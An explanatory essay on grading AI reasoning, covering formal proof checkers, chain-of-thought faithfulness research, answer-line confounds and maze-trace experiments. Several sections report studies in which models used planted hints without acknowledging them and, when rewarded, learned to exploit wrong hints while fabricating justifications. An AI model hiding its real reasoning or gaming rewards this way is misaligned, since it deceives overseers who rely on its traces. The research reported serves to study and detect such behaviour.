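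ProofGrid, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou released in May 2026, avoids translation by having models write in a formal language small enough to explain in a short prompt. A typical rule is that "p" and "if p then q" together give "q". The symbols have no meaning, so knowledge of mathematics does not help. The 15 tasks include writing proofs, checking them and restoring missing parts. The checker accepts small slips in notation and reports the first substantive error, which gives more information than a pass or fail.

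ProofGrid tested 24 models and found large differences between some models that scored similarly on an answer-matching benchmark. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 87% and 92% on 500 MATH problems, but on one of ProofGrid's basic proof-writing tasks they scored 35%, 49% and 94% respectively.

Some of that difference may depend more on how carefully models follow formal rules than on how well they reason, since Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often had a good overall strategy but made errors carrying it out. The best models did well on several basic tasks. The hardest tasks, especially those requiring combinatorial reasoning or long proofs from low-level rules, remained far from solved. Many models were also overconfident when filling gaps in proofs.

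### Where formal checking works

Formal checking suits fields where people can state the question and all the assumptions exactly. These include most of pure mathematics, logic and theoretical computer science, and software, where the claim might be that a program never crashes. Even in mathematics, the method takes a lot of work in areas where Lean's library lacks the basic definitions and theorems.

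Lean is only partly suited to physics. It can check a derivation from stated assumptions, but physicists often use approximations without proving how large the error is. In medicine and law, most reasoning concerns evidence and judgment. Lean could confirm that a dose of 5 mg per kilogram comes to 350 mg for a 70 kg patient, but not that the patient should take the drug.

Simple word problems are a poor fit for a different reason. In the problem about a man who uses six face masks a day for two days, the solver's main task is to realize that the answer is 6 × 2. A formal statement of the problem would already contain that product, so the computer would check only the arithmetic.

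## Whether the written steps are the right thing to grade

Lean almost never accepts an invalid step. Graders of ordinary prose may one day be nearly as reliable, but the model judges tested by Taşaltı and colleagues are far from it. Some objections to step-level grading would remain even with a perfect grader. The steps may not describe how the model reached its answer, and many users don't need them.

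### Early tests of faithfulness

A reasoning trace is *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that traces can be unfaithful. In one experiment, the correct answer to every example question was (A). This pattern influenced the models' answers to new questions, but their explanations did not mention it.

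In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changed. The 175-billion-parameter model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test they cut the reasoning short, and in another they inserted a mistake and had the model continue from there. For example, they changed "24% of 30%" to "20% of 30%", and the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and chose a wrong option.

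The effect varied widely by task. Having the full reasoning changed the model's answer over 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The model could answer 82% to 96% of the science questions without written reasoning, compared with 28% of the algebra problems. Written steps therefore seem to matter most on problems that a model cannot solve without them, which should include much of a hard benchmark. On most tasks, though, larger models relied on the steps less.

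Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, and rewording the reasoning made little difference. For this model, the benefit apparently came from the meaning of the steps.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2025, Anthropic tested two models that write long reasoning traces, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. It added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen a particular answer, or fake metadata containing an answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's did so 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

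In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this over 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of traces. They often made up an argument for the wrong option instead. Anthropic cautions that the questions were not hard enough to require a trace, and that a model might be unable to hide its real reasoning on harder tasks.

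In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Over 41,832 runs, the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this share better than model size did. An earlier study, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found that reasoning models mention such cues much more often than other models do.

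These percentages depend on the method used to decide whether a trace acknowledges a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) reports that three automatic methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. Agreement between the methods, measured by kappa, was as low as 0.06 for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. Young concludes that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that a single number can capture.

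The rates also depend on which text the grader reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. In 55.4% of them, the trace mentioned the hint but the reply did not. The reverse happened in only 0.5%. A grader who reads only the reply would miss most of the mentions. However, the study identified mentions by keyword search, and a trace can mention a hint without stating that the answer depends on it.

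### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a neural network does many computations in parallel and any readable account has to leave some out. In their hint tests on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of traces were classed as unfaithful. They then made the models unlearn individual steps from these traces. For the smaller of two Llama models, at least half of the traces they could examine contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. The larger one gave similar results in most settings. A later version of the paper extends the comparison to reasoning models.

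They also sampled several traces per question. With 16 traces, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor's hint was close to 90% for a Gemma model and below 50% for the two Llama models. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra samples barely raised this chance. The Gemma result is weaker evidence than it looks, because 16 independent traces would reach about 89% even if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint. Someone who read a single trace would then miss the hint 87% of the time.

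*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a model may also leave out a hint because mentioning it does not help solve the problem. The steps it does write could still influence the answer. The hint tests therefore show that a trace is not a full account of why a model chose an answer, but they do not show that the written steps had no influence on that choice.

### When a test tracks the answer line

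Tests that edit the reasoning can also change the stated answer. Many solutions to GSM8K problems end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and researchers who corrupt the last third of a solution usually corrupt that line too. A drop in accuracy could then mean only that the model had been copying the stated answer.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, had Qwen 2.5-3B read finished solutions and give the answer. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered the model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed only the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points.

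Garcia then varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table shows how often two models gave the correct answer.

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Corrupting the steps lowered scores by at most 5 points when the answer line was correct. A wrong answer line lowered scores by at least 60 points, even when every step before it was correct. The steps still had some influence, since models given a wrong answer line did much better when the steps were correct. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that models often copied a wrong final value that researchers had inserted into the trace.

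Larger models may be less affected. When correct steps ended in a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B never gave the correct answer, but the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 39% of the time and Qwen 2.5-32B 94% of the time. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the 7B model was given a more forceful version of the wrong line. Garcia tested no model above 32 billion parameters.

In these experiments, models read a finished solution. When models wrote their own, fewer than 5% settled on the answer early, so the steps may well matter during writing. The confound affects some of the 2023 tests more than others. Cutting a solution short removes its answer line, but when Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake, the model rewrote everything after it, including the answer line. A changed answer in that test is therefore better evidence that the steps had an effect.

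Garcia recommends that such studies measure how often the model can answer from the question alone, record where the solution states its answer, and corrupt each part of the solution in turn.

### Correct paths after irrelevant traces

A more radical objection is that a trace can help a model even if its content has nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Before giving the path, each model wrote a trace in the style of A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* explores the cell n with the lowest value of

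f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g is the number of moves from the start, and h estimates the moves left as the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The trace lists each cell when the algorithm discovers it and again when the algorithm finishes with it. A program can replay this list and check every operation, which is impossible for reasoning in ordinary English.

The team then made a second training set by swapping traces between mazes. Each maze kept its correct path, but its trace described a search through a different maze. The table shows how the models did on new mazes of the kind they had trained on and on unfamiliar cave-like mazes.

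| Training mazes | Traces in training | Correct paths, familiar mazes | Valid traces among those | Correct paths, cave mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Matching | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| With loops | Matching | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace with a correct path, yet they found more correct paths than the models trained on matching traces. Training with either kind of trace was far better than training with none. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from a consistent pattern in the training data. In support, they found that swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, which recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%.

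Further training that rewarded correct paths did not reliably improve the traces. The model trained on matching traces of mazes with loops rose in accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but its trace validity fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Validity rose slightly for the corresponding model trained on mazes without loops.

The models had only about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes. The validity test was also strict, since one bad operation among thousands of tokens failed a trace. The experiment shows that a model can benefit from writing a trace with irrelevant content, but it doesn't show that large models do this when they solve algebra problems. Lanham and colleagues found that dots did not help their model, though it had never been trained on them.

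Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a larger pretrained model, and from a companion study on question answering. An earlier maze study, *Beyond A\** (2024), found that search traces helped most when training data were scarce. On over 90% of test mazes, its models reproduced traces and paths thousands of tokens long with no wrong tokens. Models can therefore learn to write valid traces, but the study did not test irrelevant ones, so it cannot show that validity was what helped.

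### Exploration is not argument

Suppose a problem asks whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive integer n. In its trace, a model notes that the first values are 43, 47 and 53 and says the answer is yes. It then tries n = 40, gets 1,681 = 41², and changes the answer to no. The written solution needs only that counterexample. A grader that stops at the first error would give the trace a very low score because it contains a false claim, even though making a conjecture and then testing it is good problem solving.

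Such a grader also cannot measure how well a model recovers from mistakes. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) gave a small model 100 problems whose solutions already began with a mistaken step. A first-error rule would score all of these solutions zero, even those that reached the right answer. The model reached it on 19 problems after ordinary training and on 24 after training that included flawed openings, although a difference of five problems could be chance.

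An abandoned line of reasoning can even be better than the one the model follows to its answer. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) split traces at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", then had the model continue from each point. The most common answer among the continuations was up to 13 percentage points more accurate than the original answer on AIME 2024. In one example, the original trace ended in 50, but the most common answer was 96, which was correct. Some of the gain may come from more computation, because each continuation could use up to 8,192 new tokens.

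Some exploration is not useful. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a model that keeps returning to claims it has already examined, and finds that correct traces tend to be shorter than incorrect ones. A grader could reasonably mark this repetition down as inefficient, but it is a different fault from an invalid argument. Evaluators usually grade the written solution as an argument and, if the trace matters too, grade it under rules that let the model recover from mistakes.

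### Users who need only the answer, and traces that outsiders cannot see

Many users need only a correct result. Someone who asks for the factors of 391 can multiply 17 by 23 and ignore how the model found them. When users cannot easily check an answer, they need to know how often the model is right on similar problems, and grading final answers measures this directly.

Outsiders see at most a summary of the trace from most leading closed models, so a benchmark that graded traces would have to exclude those models or compare their summaries with the full traces of open-weight models. A summary might omit an abandoned error, which would make the closed model look more careful. Written solutions avoid this problem because a benchmark can require one from every model.

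If developers train models to earn high step grades, the models may learn to write higher-scoring steps without reasoning any better. The grades would then be weaker evidence of sound reasoning.

### When the argument is part of the product

The case for grading steps is strongest where people need the argument itself. A mathematician who asks for a proof cannot use a statement that the theorem is true. A student who learns to simplify 16/64 by cancelling the sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, but will get 12/24 wrong with the same method. A doctor needs to know whether a drug recommendation accounts for the patient's kidney disease. A lawyer needs the statute that supports a claim as well as a prediction of who will win.

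Graders can judge such an argument without making claims about the model's internal computation, because a proof's validity does not depend on how its author found it. For the same reason, a valid argument should not lose marks for taking a different route from the reference solution.

This also answers much of the objection from hint tests. Anthropic describes a medical question about which of four things increases cancer risk, with a hint that points to fish, a wrong answer. The model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint. A medical expert could find the false claims in that argument without knowing about the hint. If the hint had been correct and the argument sound, the written solution would deserve full marks, but the grader could not conclude that the model would have found the answer without help.

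### Do step grades predict performance on new problems?

Developers and researchers often want a benchmark to predict how a model will do on unfamiliar problems. Step grades are useful for this only if they improve the prediction. Researchers could test this by taking models with similar final-answer scores but different step scores and comparing them on unfamiliar problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 differed in this way in the Open Proof Corpus and would have been a suitable pair.

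The maze experiments come close to such a test, and in them trace validity was a poor guide to performance. The two models trained with traces on mazes without loops solved familiar mazes about equally often. Yet nearly all of one model's traces were valid, and none of the other's were. On the cave mazes, the model with valid traces solved none and the other solved 11.7%. On mazes with long corridors, they were nearly tied, at 54.0% and 52.6%.

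That result may not carry over to problems where the answer depends on the written steps. If a solver uses the right-triangle formula on a 3-4-5 triangle without checking for a right angle, a reader who notices can predict a wrong answer for sides 5, 5 and 6. Benchmark designers can test that prediction by adding the second triangle and grading only the final answer.
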